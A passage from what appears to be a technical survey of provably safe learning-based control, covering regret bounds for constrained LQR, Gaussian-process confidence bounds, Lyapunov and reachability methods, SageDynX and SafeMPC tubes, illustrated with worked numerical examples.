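| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | One dimension | Expected position | Best in a general class of corrected controllers | $\sqrt T$ for large noise, otherwise $T^{2/3}$ |
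| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | One dimension | Expected position | Best truncated linear controller | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Many dimensions | Chance constraint at each step, Gaussian noise | Best linear controller under the same chance constraints | $\sqrt T$ |

The kind of limit makes a large practical difference. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues allows each limit to be violated up to 50,000 times on average in a million steps, while Li and colleagues guarantee no violations with high probability. A designer could try to protect the whole run by setting $\delta$ to $0.05/T$, but the constant in the regret bound is a polynomial in $1/\delta$, so the theorem as stated would no longer give regret of order $\sqrt T$.

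The 2026 result also has to use chance constraints for the actions, because a linear controller turns unbounded noise into unbounded actions. The proof does not cover what happens when an action requires more torque than a motor can produce.

The choice of benchmark can change the sign of the regret. Take $a = b = 1$, Gaussian noise with variance 1, cost $x^2 + u^2$, and an expected position that must stay between −2 and 2. The noise can carry the state arbitrarily far, so the only linear controller that always respects the limit is $K = 1$, which aims for zero at every step and has an average cost of 2 per step. A truncated linear controller with $K = 0.618$ almost never needs correction and averages about 1.62. Over a million steps, a learner that averages 1.70 has a regret of −300,000 against the best safe linear controller and about +80,000 against the truncated one. Schiffer and Janson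 point out more generally that safe linear controllers can be a very weak benchmark, in part because they must treat both boundaries alike even when one is much closer.

*Achieving Performance and Safety in Large Scale Systems with Saturation* (2020) supports this for known dynamics. It blends linear controllers into a non-linear one that is guaranteed to outperform every linear controller on a class of constrained LQR problems. In these problems, the agent minimises its average cost but must stay safe under rare worst-case disturbances. A linear controller has to use the same gain for ordinary and worst-case disturbances.

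The constants are also large. In the full statement of their theorem, Hutchinson and colleagues prescribe a warm-up of more than $90{,}000\sqrt T$ steps. That is over 90 million steps for a run of a million, and the warm-up fits inside the run only if $T$ exceeds about 8 billion. The 2025 proof by Schiffer and Janson relies on a lemma that holds when the model error is below $1/(\log T)^{46}$. A warm-up that is accurate to $T^{-1/4}$ reaches this only when $T$ has more than 500 digits. Such numbers are usually chosen to make a proof convenient, and the algorithms may work well in much shorter runs, but the theorems do not cover those runs. The comparison of 10,000 with 1,000 therefore describes how regret grows and does not predict the regret an engineer would measure.

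Nobody has yet shown regret of order $\sqrt T$ for robust limits in many dimensions. Schiffer and Janson also leave open whether any algorithm can achieve even $T^{2/3}$ regret against the best safe controller, linear or nonlinear.

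## Proofs for Gaussian-process dynamics: enlarging the safe set

Unlike an agent with a linear model, an agent with a GP model at first knows the dynamics only near its data, so it may be able to certify only a small part of the safe region. Most proofs for GP dynamics therefore concern how an agent can enlarge the certified region without leaving it.

### A confidence bound that holds everywhere

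The GP's standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ describes the uncertainty at one state-action pair $z$. A safety proof needs a stronger statement, because the agent visits thousands of inputs and chooses each one after looking at the data. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a bound that covers all inputs at once. Suppose the state has $q$ coordinates, the RKHS norm of each coordinate of the dynamics is at most $B$, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

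$$|f_i(z) - \mu_{n,i}(z)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_{n,i}(z)$$

for every coordinate $i$, every input $z$ and every number of observations $n$, where

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2 I_n + 2\ln(q/\delta)}, \qquad I_n = \tfrac12 \ln\det\big(I + K_n/\sigma^2\big).$$

The first term, $B$, covers the error from smoothing. The GP pulls its prediction towards the prior mean, and a function with a larger norm can lie further from that mean. The second term, $\ln(q/\delta)$, grows slowly as the required confidence increases. For one coordinate, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises $2\ln(q/\delta)$ only from about 6 to 14. The remaining term, the information gain $I_n$, measures how much the observations have reduced the uncertainty about $f$. It covers the error from noise, since the more a model learns from noisy data, the more the noise can distort its predictions.

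More data thus shrinks $\sigma_n$ but raises $\beta_n$, and the kernel determines which effect is larger. For example, with a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a single coordinate, a hundred observations at one input give an information gain of 4.6, so $\beta_n$ is 4.9. The standard deviation at that input is 0.01, and the true value lies within 0.05 of the prediction. If the hundred observations are at inputs many length scales apart, the information gain is 231 and $\beta_n$ is 22.6. The standard deviation at each observed input is about 0.1, so the error bound is 2.25, which is useless because the norm bound alone implies $|f(z)| \le 1$.

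The maximum information gain $\gamma_n$ is the largest value of $I_n$ over all choices of $n$ inputs. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) describes it as the effective dimension of the kernel. With a linear kernel and a one-dimensional input between −1 and 1, a hundred observations can yield at most the 4.6 above. In $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_n$ grows like $d \log n$ for the linear kernel, like $(\log n)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel, and roughly like $n^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$.

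Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems …*, use nearly the same formula to keep a system inside a safe set that the designer fixes in advance. They still assume a known $B$ for each coordinate, and they also assume that the designer knows exactly how the actions enter the dynamics.

### Why exploration comes to an end

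The information gain also limits how long an agent can go on finding uncertain inputs. Let $w_n(z) = 2\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ be the width of the confidence interval at $z$. A measurement at $z$ adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma_n^2(z)/\sigma^2)$ to the information gain. If the width is at least $\varepsilon$, then $\sigma_n(z)$ is at least $\varepsilon/(2\beta_n)$, so the measurement adds at least about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\beta_n^2\sigma^2}.$$

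The sum of these contributions cannot exceed $\gamma_n$. The number of measurements at inputs this uncertain is therefore at most of order $\beta_n^2\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$.

For example, suppose no choice of 1,000 measurements can yield more than 10 units of information. With $B$, $\delta$ and $\sigma$ as before, $\beta_n$ stays below 6.1. A measurement where the interval is at least 0.2 wide then adds at least 0.013 units, so the agent can make at most about 750 such measurements. After that, every input it can measure has an interval narrower than 0.2. Halving the width roughly quadruples the number of measurements.

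The argument works only if $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. Since $\beta_n^2$ grows like $\gamma_n$, the information gain $\gamma_n$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Linear and squared-exponential kernels satisfy this in any dimension. By the growth rate above, a Matérn kernel satisfies it only if $\nu > d/2$. For a car with four state variables and two actions, $d = 6$, so $\nu$ must be greater than 3, which excludes the popular choice $\nu = 5/2$.

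The confidence bound and the limit on measurements keep an agent safe only if it also has a rule for deciding, from the interval at each input, what it may do next.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $v$ gives every state a value, zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If a policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state (other than the target) in the set where $v(x) \le c$, then a system that starts in this set stays in it and converges to the target. Such a set is a region of attraction. For a mechanical system, total energy is often a good candidate for $v$.

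Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this test to dynamics that the agent knows only through a GP. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that only the measurements are noisy, and that the designer supplies $v$ and a first policy that is stable near the target. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, its value at the next state is at most

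$$u_n(x) = v(\mu_n(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,\pi(x)),$$

and the policy passes the test at $x$ if $u_n(x) < v(x)$.

With $v(x) = |x|$ and $\beta_n = 4$, suppose the GP predicts a next state of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05 at $x = 1$. The upper bound is 0.9, which is below 1, so the policy passes. At $x = 1.5$ the GP predicts 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The upper bound is 1.6, so the policy fails even though the predicted state is closer to the origin. If the agent takes measurements inside the certified region that halve the standard deviation at 1.5, the upper bound falls to 1.4. The certified region can then grow to include 1.5, provided the states in between pass too.

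A computer cannot run this test at infinitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues run it on a grid, chosen so that every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and demand a larger decrease:

$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_\Delta \tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v .$$

The constants $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change. The extra margin guarantees that $v$ also falls at states between the grid points. If all three constants are 1 and $\tau = 0.01$, the margin is 0.03. States within 0.03 of the target cannot meet this condition, because $v$ cannot fall below zero. The exploration analysis assumes the decrease on the initial safe set, so that set must include these states.

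The size of the grid is the main practical obstacle. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates, so adding coordinates also requires finer spacing. For states between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and $\tau = 0.01$, a regular grid needs 100 points in one dimension, 40,000 in two and about 26 billion in four. However, the agent does not have to run the test in real time, because it can keep using its last certified policy until the computation finishes.

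To collect data, the agent may try an action only if the upper bound on $v$ at the next state is at most $c_n$, the level of $v$ that bounds the certified region. The current policy can then bring the agent back even if the action was unhelpful. Among the permitted state-action pairs, the agent measures the one with the widest interval. It then refits the GP and looks for the policy with the largest certified region.

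Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has certified at least as much as an oracle that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ throughout its own safe set. The bound on this number grows with the number of grid points in the final set. The result applies to an idealised agent that can steer to any state in the region and solve a policy search that Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable. Their practical algorithm replaces the exact search with gradient descent and loses the guarantee of full exploration.

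They tested the practical algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell, and the new policy performed much better than the initial one. They found the theoretical $\beta_n$ too cautious and fixed it at 2, so the proof as stated does not cover this run. A pendulum also has only two state variables, which keeps the grid small.

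### A game against the disturbance

A region of attraction requires the system to converge to a target, but often it is enough to avoid certain states forever. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the system out of those states. It treats safety as a continuous-time game between the controller, which tries to keep the system within its limits, and an adversary, which picks the worst disturbance from a bounded set.

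Let $l(x)$ be the distance from the state to the nearest limit, negative outside the permitted region. The value $V(x)$ of the game is the smallest $l$ along the whole future path when both players play optimally. The safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. For a game that ends at time $T$, the value solves

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_{d \in \hat D(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

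and the safe set for all time follows as $T$ grows. While $V(x) > 0$, the agent may take any action that any learning algorithm proposes. At the boundary it must take the action that wins the game.

Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a GP to bound the disturbance. They treat everything the physical model misses as an unknown function $d(x)$ of the state, fit a GP to the model's errors, and let the adversary choose any value within two or three standard deviations of the GP's mean. More data narrows this range, so the safe set grows.

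Suppose a vehicle moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If an unknown force can accelerate it towards the wall by up to 2 metres per second squared, its guaranteed deceleration is only 1 metre per second squared, and it needs up to 2 metres to stop. Once data have reduced the bound on this unknown acceleration to 0.5, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 2.5 and the vehicle needs at most 0.8 metres. The agent can then safely get much closer to the wall at the same speed.

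If the reduced bound is wrong, the vehicle may crash. When the true disturbance near the wall is 1, the vehicle needs a metre to stop, so an agent that starts to brake 0.8 metres from the wall hits it. Akametalu and colleagues therefore compare the disturbance with the model during operation. When a measured value comes close to the edge of its predicted interval, the agent treats its current value of $V$ as the new boundary and immediately takes the safe action. An agent that detects the growing disturbance at 1.5 metres stops in time.

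This rule works because the safe set contains smaller sets nested inside one another. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any $\alpha \ge 0$, the safe policy keeps the system inside the set where $V(x) \ge \alpha$ if the disturbance bound is correct on that set's boundary, even if it is wrong elsewhere. An agent that retreats early therefore has many boundaries on which the bound could hold, while the ordinary method relies on the outermost one. If the bound is wrong on all of them, the guarantee is lost, but retreating early may still help. In a quadrotor test by Akametalu and colleagues, it kept the vehicle off the ground even though the model was wrong everywhere.

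A learner that ignores the boundary may repeatedly reach it. In a simulation of a cart that swings up a pole on a one-metre track, Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty that grows as $V$ approaches its limit. The learner finished the task sooner, and the safe controller intervened less often. The simulation used a fixed bound on the disturbance, so it tested the penalty but not the GP.

This takes even more computation than Lyapunov functions do, because the equation has to be solved on a grid covering the whole state space, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million grid points and twelve require $10^{24}$. Akametalu and colleagues recompute the safe set only after each batch of data and model a quadrotor's vertical motion with just three variables. Fisac and colleagues also restrict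 their examples to few dimensions. They point to methods that split a large system into weakly connected parts, which helps only if the system has such parts.

### Planning a way back

An agent can check one plan at a time instead of computing a safe set for the whole state space. It starts in a small region known to be safe and accepts a plan only if the plan is sure to lead back there.

Earlier work used this idea with known dynamics. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers an agent that moves between finitely many states, such as a rover on a map. The destination of each move is known but its safety is not, so the GP models the safety function. The algorithm provably explores everything the rover can reach safely, and it never enters a state without a safe way out. A drone in an unknown wind has the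 opposite problem, since the locations of the walls may be known but the effects of its actions are not.

Unknown dynamics make exploration harder because the agent cannot be sure of reaching the place that it wants to measure. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent can get there. Prajapat and colleagues solve it with a method whose full version they call SageDynX. Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of all dynamics within the confidence bound. At each planning step, the agent looks for a policy over the next $H$ steps that meets two conditions:

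- For every $f$ in $\mathcal F_n$ and every disturbance, the policy respects all limits and ends in the known safe set.
- For at least one $f$ in $\mathcal F_n$, the policy visits a state-action pair where the interval is at least $\varepsilon_d$ wide.

The first condition is pessimistic and provides safety. The second is optimistic, because the true dynamics may carry the agent somewhere else. But a plan that misses its target still yields information. Suppose the agent passed only through places where the interval was narrower than some smaller number $\varepsilon_c$. The model was then accurate to within $\varepsilon_c$ at every step, so the true path stayed close to the planned one. With noise of at most $\bar\eta$, the distance between them is less than

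$$S\,(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta), \qquad S = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} (L + L_w)^k ,$$

where $L$ and $L_w$ limit how fast the dynamics and the interval width change with the state. The agent therefore passed near the target. The width at the target can exceed the width at the nearby point by at most $L_w$ times the distance, so it must be less than

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w S\,(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta).$$

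This contradicts the choice of target, so the agent must have passed through a point where the interval was at least $\varepsilon_c$ wide, whether or not it reached the target.

The sum $S$ makes the guarantee weaker for longer plans. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_c = 0.01$ and $\bar\eta = 0.001$, a ten-step plan requires a target width of 0.028, while a 31-step plan requires 0.21, so the agent can stop with a much less accurate model when it uses the longer plan.

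### When SageDynX finishes

Each plan yields at least one informative measurement, and the information-gain argument limits their number. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent respects all limits at all times and stops exploring after at most $n^*$ plans, where $n^*$ is the largest integer with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{8H}{\varepsilon_c^2\,\ln(1+H/\sigma^2)} .$$

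Exploration takes at most $n^* H$ time steps. By the end, the agent can certify every policy that keeps a margin $\varepsilon$ from all limits under the true dynamics and that the agent can reach through a continuous series of such policies. It may need a few extra steps to move to the right starting point inside the safe set. The agent explores in a single run, whereas ActSafe and similar methods return the system to its starting state after every episode.

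The margin $\varepsilon$ can be large. With the ten-step numbers above and a policy that varies no faster than the state, the proof's formula gives a margin of about 1.8, even though the agent explores until no safe plan can aim for a place where the interval is at least 0.028 wide. More measurements can reduce the margin only to about 0.13, because noise of 0.001 accumulates along the plan. According to the paper, the smallest possible margin is proportional to the size of the noise.

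The proof also needs a starting region that meets two strong conditions. A known policy must keep the system inside the region for every $f$ in $\mathcal F_n$, and the agent must be able to move between any two states in the region within a fixed time. Designers can often find such a region around a resting state, such as a drone hovering in place.

SageDynX calculates an optimistic upper bound on the reward of the best safe policy and a pessimistic lower bound on the reward it can already achieve safely. It stops when the two are close, even if it has not learned all the dynamics. Until then, it explores near the path that looks best and replans as soon as it has new measurements. It must always have a safe way back to the starting region, but it rarely has to return. This version relies on the additional assumption that the agent knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\varepsilon_c$.

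They also derive a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels respectively, it is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{q/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{q/\nu} .$$

For the squared-exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most about $\varepsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{2q}$ samples. The authors describe this as matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With four state variables, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the other constants set to 1, the lower bound is about 200,000 samples and the upper bound about 2 billion. For the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ and the same values, the lower bound alone is about 16 million.

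The proof of the lower bound uses a simple system in which the next state depends only on the action and the safety limits have no effect. Finding the best action then amounts to finding the maximum of an unknown function. The bound therefore measures how hard it is to learn smooth functions in general, without the difficulty that safety adds.

### Racing and drone simulations

In simulation, Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with a method that never learned from new data and one that explored first and pursued reward only afterwards. They measured regret as the distance from the path of an agent that knows the dynamics, averaged over ten runs.

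| | Car racing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables and actions | 4 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| Features in the model | 9 | 21 |
| Task | Follow a path around a track | Follow a heart-shaped path |
| Exploration phase of the two-stage method | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |

In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the alternatives, and no violations were observed. For the car, computing one sequence of actions took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor and a graphics card, roughly half the simulated time step of 60 milliseconds.

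These runs support the exploration strategy more than the safety guarantee. The models were GPs with a short list of features, so they had far fewer unknowns than a squared-exponential model. The planner checked each plan against 15 sampled dynamics instead of every $f$ in $\mathcal F_n$, because it is hard to bound every path that a GP allows over many steps. A theorem allows such sampling if the planner tightens the limits to compensate, but the runs omitted the tightening and used a number of samples chosen by trial.

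### Smooth probabilities instead of smooth dynamics

SageDynX requires bounded noise. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows unbounded noise whose size depends on the state, as when a drone flies through a patch of turbulence. The agent chooses among controllers described by a few parameters $\theta$. It learns the probability density $p_\theta(t,x)$ of the state $x$ at time $t$ under each controller, instead of predicting the next state, and uses this density to estimate the probability that the system is in the safe region.

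They assume that this density belongs to a Sobolev space of order $\nu$, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order $\nu$ exist and have finite total size. The order must exceed half the number of state variables and half the number of controller parameters plus one. A Sobolev space is essentially the RKHS of a Matérn kernel, so the confidence bounds have the same form as before. They expect smooth dynamics to produce smooth densities but leave the proof to later work. They also need upper bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions, so the designer still has to supply bounds like $B$.

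The agent starts with one safe controller that ends in a region from which someone can reset the system. It repeatedly runs the most uncertain controller whose estimated probabilities of safety and reset, minus their error margins, exceed chosen thresholds. The theorem guarantees that every controller the agent runs meets the thresholds, and that the estimates are accurate to order $\eta$ when the agent stops. But the safety threshold, like a chance constraint, applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run.

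The guarantee requires a lot of data because the agent must run each controller many times to estimate a density. For four state variables, two controller parameters and $\nu = 7$, the exponents in the theorem imply that halving the error takes about 110 times as many runs.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a square arena with turbulence in one part, and let the agent try 1,000 controllers. With both thresholds at 0.9, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability over the whole range of controllers was 0.70. It fell to 0.37 with thresholds of 0.5 and to 0.002 without any limits. The strict agent's error was probably so large because its model predicts values near zero far from its data. The agent therefore errs on the side of caution by treating safe controllers as unsafe, but it had certified little of the range.

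### Safe behaviour across a gap

In that simulation, exploration slowed down where the true probability of safety was close to the threshold. According to the paper, it may stop altogether inside the connected set of safe controllers that contains the first one. The theorem for SageDynX has the same restriction, since it covers only policies connected to the starting set by a continuous series of safe policies. The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues enlarges a single region around one target and can never certify a separate region.

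For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, while every path in between leads to a collision. An agent that starts by passing on the left can improve its policy through small safe changes, but no series of such changes will lead it to pass on the right. If the road on the right might be icy, the agent would have to drive there to certify that route as safe, which it is not allowed to do until the route is certified.

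How strict this limit is depends on the model. Suppose an output must stay above zero and the true function is $(z-2)(z-6)$, which is positive below 2 and above 6. An agent that knows the function is quadratic can determine it from three exact measurements between 0 and 1, then certify every input above 6 without entering the unsafe gap between 2 and 6. An agent with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 cannot certify those inputs, because even after a hundred measurements between 0 and 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the model's standard deviation at 6 is still more than 99.9% of its prior value. More data from below 2 would hardly help. The designer would have to supply a stronger model or a second starting policy on the far side of the gap.

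## Predicting many steps ahead with a Gaussian process

An agent that plans a trip out of its safe region and back needs predictions for the whole trip. The GP confidence bound covers only one step, giving a range for the next state when the current state and action are known exactly. After that step, the agent no longer knows its state exactly, so the input to the next prediction is uncertain.

Small errors can therefore grow large. If a model adds an error of at most 0.01 at each step and the dynamics increase any existing error by 20% per step, the prediction can be off by 0.07 after five steps and by 1.87 after twenty.

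The uncertainty also changes shape. A linear function turns a Gaussian distribution into another Gaussian, but a nonlinear function generally does not. If the state $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next state is $x^2$, the next state is never negative and its distribution has a long right tail.

Finally, the errors at different steps are linked, because the same unknown function acts at every step. Suppose $x_{t+1} = -x_t + \theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed unknown number between −0.2 and 0.2. The system returns to its starting point after two steps, whatever $\theta$ is. A method that lets $\theta$ change from step to step allows an error of up to 0.4 after two steps and up to 2 after ten. Ignoring the link can also make a method overconfident. If $x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta$ and $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation after ten steps is 1.0, but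 a method that treats the ten errors as independent computes 0.32.

### Moment matching

Moment matching replaces the true distribution of the state at every step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. If the current state is approximately Gaussian with mean $m_t$ and covariance $S_t$, the next mean and covariance are

$$m_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_n(x_t,u_t)\big], \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Sigma_n(x_t,u_t)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big[\mu_n(x_t,u_t)\big] + W .$$

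The averages are over $x_t$. The matrix $\Sigma_n$ has the GP's variances on its diagonal, and $W$ is the noise covariance. The next state's covariance is thus the sum of the GP's uncertainty about the function, the spread due to uncertainty in $x_t$, and the noise.

For a squared-exponential kernel these averages have exact formulas. The GP's mean is its prior mean plus a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves centred on the data points $x_i$, and in one dimension, with the action fixed, the average height of such a curve is

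$$\mathbb{E}\big[k(x_t,x_i)\big] = s^2\,\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+S_t}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m_t-x_i)^2}{2(\ell^2+S_t)}\right).$$

An uncertain state therefore flattens and widens each curve.

The recursion is an approximation because the next step starts from the fitted Gaussian instead of the true distribution. In the example with $x^2$, the mean and variance after one step are 1 and 2, and moment matching gets both right. After two steps the state is $x^4$, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 96. Moment matching still gives the correct mean but a variance of only 16, because the Gaussian fitted after the first step lacks the long tail of $x^2$.

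The tail matters for safety even after one step. Under the fitted Gaussian, the probability that the next state exceeds 5.24, three standard deviations above the mean, is 0.13%, but the true probability is 2.2%. The standard recursion also treats the GP's errors at successive steps as independent, which has the consequences described above.

Moment matching therefore does not prove that the true system respects its limits. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) lists moment matching and methods that linearise the dynamics among the approximations that are easy to compute but make safety hard to ensure.

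### Tubes of ellipsoids

Another approach is to compute, for each future step, a region that is sure to contain the state. These regions form a tube around the planned path. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) uses such tubes in a predictive controller, often called SafeMPC. The controller plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

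The regions are ellipsoids,

$$\mathcal{E}(c,Q) = \{x : (x-c)^\top Q^{-1}(x-c) \le 1\},$$

with centre $c$ and shape matrix $Q$. The dynamics are again a known model $h$ plus an error $g$ that a GP learns. To move an ellipsoid forward one step under a fixed action $u$, the method linearises $h$ at the centre. If $A$ is the matrix of slopes of $h$ with respect to the state, the linearised model produces a new ellipsoid with centre $h(c,u)+\mu_n(c,u)$ and shape $AQA^\top$.

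This ellipsoid would be enough if $h$ were linear, $g$ were constant across the region, and the GP were exact. To cover the possible errors, the method adds a box whose half-width in coordinate $j$ is

$$\tilde d_j = \beta\,\sigma_{n,j}(c,u) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h,j}\, l^2 + L_g\, l ,$$

where $l$ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the old ellipsoid. The term with $\beta$ is the GP's confidence bound at the centre. The constant $L_{\nabla h,j}$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ changes, so the next term covers the linearisation error. The Lipschitz constant $L_g$ limits how much $g$ can change per unit of distance, so the last term covers the difference between the centre, where the agent consulted the GP, and the edge. The method then encloses the box in an ellipsoid and encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, which adds further slack.

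In one dimension there is no such slack, and the half-width $r$ of the tube follows

$$r_{t+1} = \big(|A| + L_g\big)\,r_t + \beta\sigma_n + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, r_t^2 .$$

The Lipschitz constant therefore has a compounding effect on the tube's width. It also bounds only how steep $g$ can be, regardless of direction. Suppose $h(x,u) = x+u$ and the true error is $g(x) = -0.3x$. The true dynamics shrink any deviation by 30% per step, but because $L_g$ is 0.3, the tube grows by 30% per step, plus the new GP error.

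The 2018 paper reduces this growth by planning feedback instead of a fixed list of actions. The action becomes $u = K(x-c)+k$, so the plan includes the agent's corrections if it drifts from the centre $c$. The 2019 paper also has a version that takes the slope of $g$ from the GP's mean. The factor $|A|+L_g$ then becomes $|A+A_\mu|+\beta L_\sigma$, where $A_\mu$ is that slope and $L_\sigma$ bounds how fast the GP's standard deviation changes. The curvature of the GP's mean adds to the quadratic term.

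For the example above, suppose that $\beta\sigma_n$ is 0.02 at every step, $\beta L_\sigma$ is 0.1 and the GP has learned the correct slope. The half-widths are then:

| Tube | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, $L_g = 0.3$ | 0.18 | 0.85 | 12.6 |
| Feedback with $K=-0.5$, $L_g = 0.3$ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Fixed actions, slope from the GP | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

### What SafeMPC proves

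SafeMPC assumes that there is a backup controller and a safe region. If the system starts in that region, the backup controller keeps it within its limits forever. In the 2018 paper, the backup controller also had to keep the system inside the safe region, but in the 2019 paper the system may leave the region as long as it stays within its limits. For a car, the backup could be a simple controller that keeps it near the centre of its lane.

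The planner accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the limits on states and actions and the last one lies inside the safe region. Each limit is easy to check because an ellipsoid with center $c$ and shape matrix $Q$ satisfies $a^\top x \le b$ exactly when $a^\top c + \sqrt{a^\top Q a} \le b$.

After taking the first action, the agent looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the old plan to the end and then switches to the backup controller. The system can therefore always return to safety, provided the confidence bound holds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it respects all limits throughout its operation, which is a stronger guarantee than a chance constraint at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also combines a GP with a backup policy that intervenes only when necessary.

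The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that only the measurements are noisy. It also needs the norm bound $B$ and valid Lipschitz constants.

The tube describes the worst case, so it is a poor guide to performance. Koller and colleagues therefore let the agent plan two paths that share a first action. The agent predicts the cost of one path with an approximate method and uses ellipsoids to show that the other leads back to safety. An approximation such as moment matching can be useful here because an error in the predicted cost makes the agent less efficient but does not break the safety guarantee.

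Each new ellipsoid in a tube allows for the worst error at its own step, even if no single function could produce all these errors. Prajapat and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated car that changes lanes over 51 steps. The ellipsoids grew exponentially and were already extremely conservative at 14 steps. Over longer horizons, they became too large for the computer to handle.

### Sampling whole functions

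Prajapat and colleagues preserve the link by drawing whole functions from the GP. Each draw is a candidate for the dynamics and stays the same throughout the plan. In the example with $\theta$, each draw would have its own fixed $\theta$. The planner chooses one sequence of actions, simulates it under every draw, and requires all the resulting paths to stay within the limits.

A computer cannot store a random function's values at infinitely many inputs, so it draws them only at the inputs the simulated path reaches. It conditions each new value on those already drawn for the same function, treating them as exact measurements. The resulting paths have the same distribution as if the whole function had been drawn first.

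None of the draws will match the true dynamics exactly. The theorem needs only one draw that stays within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the truth at every input. Suppose the noise is at most $\bar w$ and the true dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$. Then, apart from a constant for how the unknown part enters the state, the true state after $k$ steps lies within

$$(\zeta+\bar w)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}L^i$$

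of the path under that draw. Since the agent does not know which draw is the close one, it puts a ball of this radius around every path.

Lipschitz constants still inflate the prediction, but they now amplify only the small error that the draws don't capture. With $L = 1.2$, no noise and a tolerance of 0.001, the radius after twenty steps is 0.19. In the example at the start of this section, an error of 0.01 per step grew to 1.87. Feedback can also help. For the simulated car, Prajapat and colleagues found a feedback rule and a way of measuring distance for which $L$ is only 1.0016. Over 51 steps, the total error is then about 53 times the error per step, compared with 51 times if the errors simply added up.

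Replanning with draws causes a problem that tubes avoid. Suppose one draw predicted that the car would be at 1.0 metres after the first step, but the car is actually at 1.3. That draw's path must now start from 1.3, and the rest of the old plan may take it past a limit. The agent would then have no safe plan, even though nothing had gone wrong with the true system.

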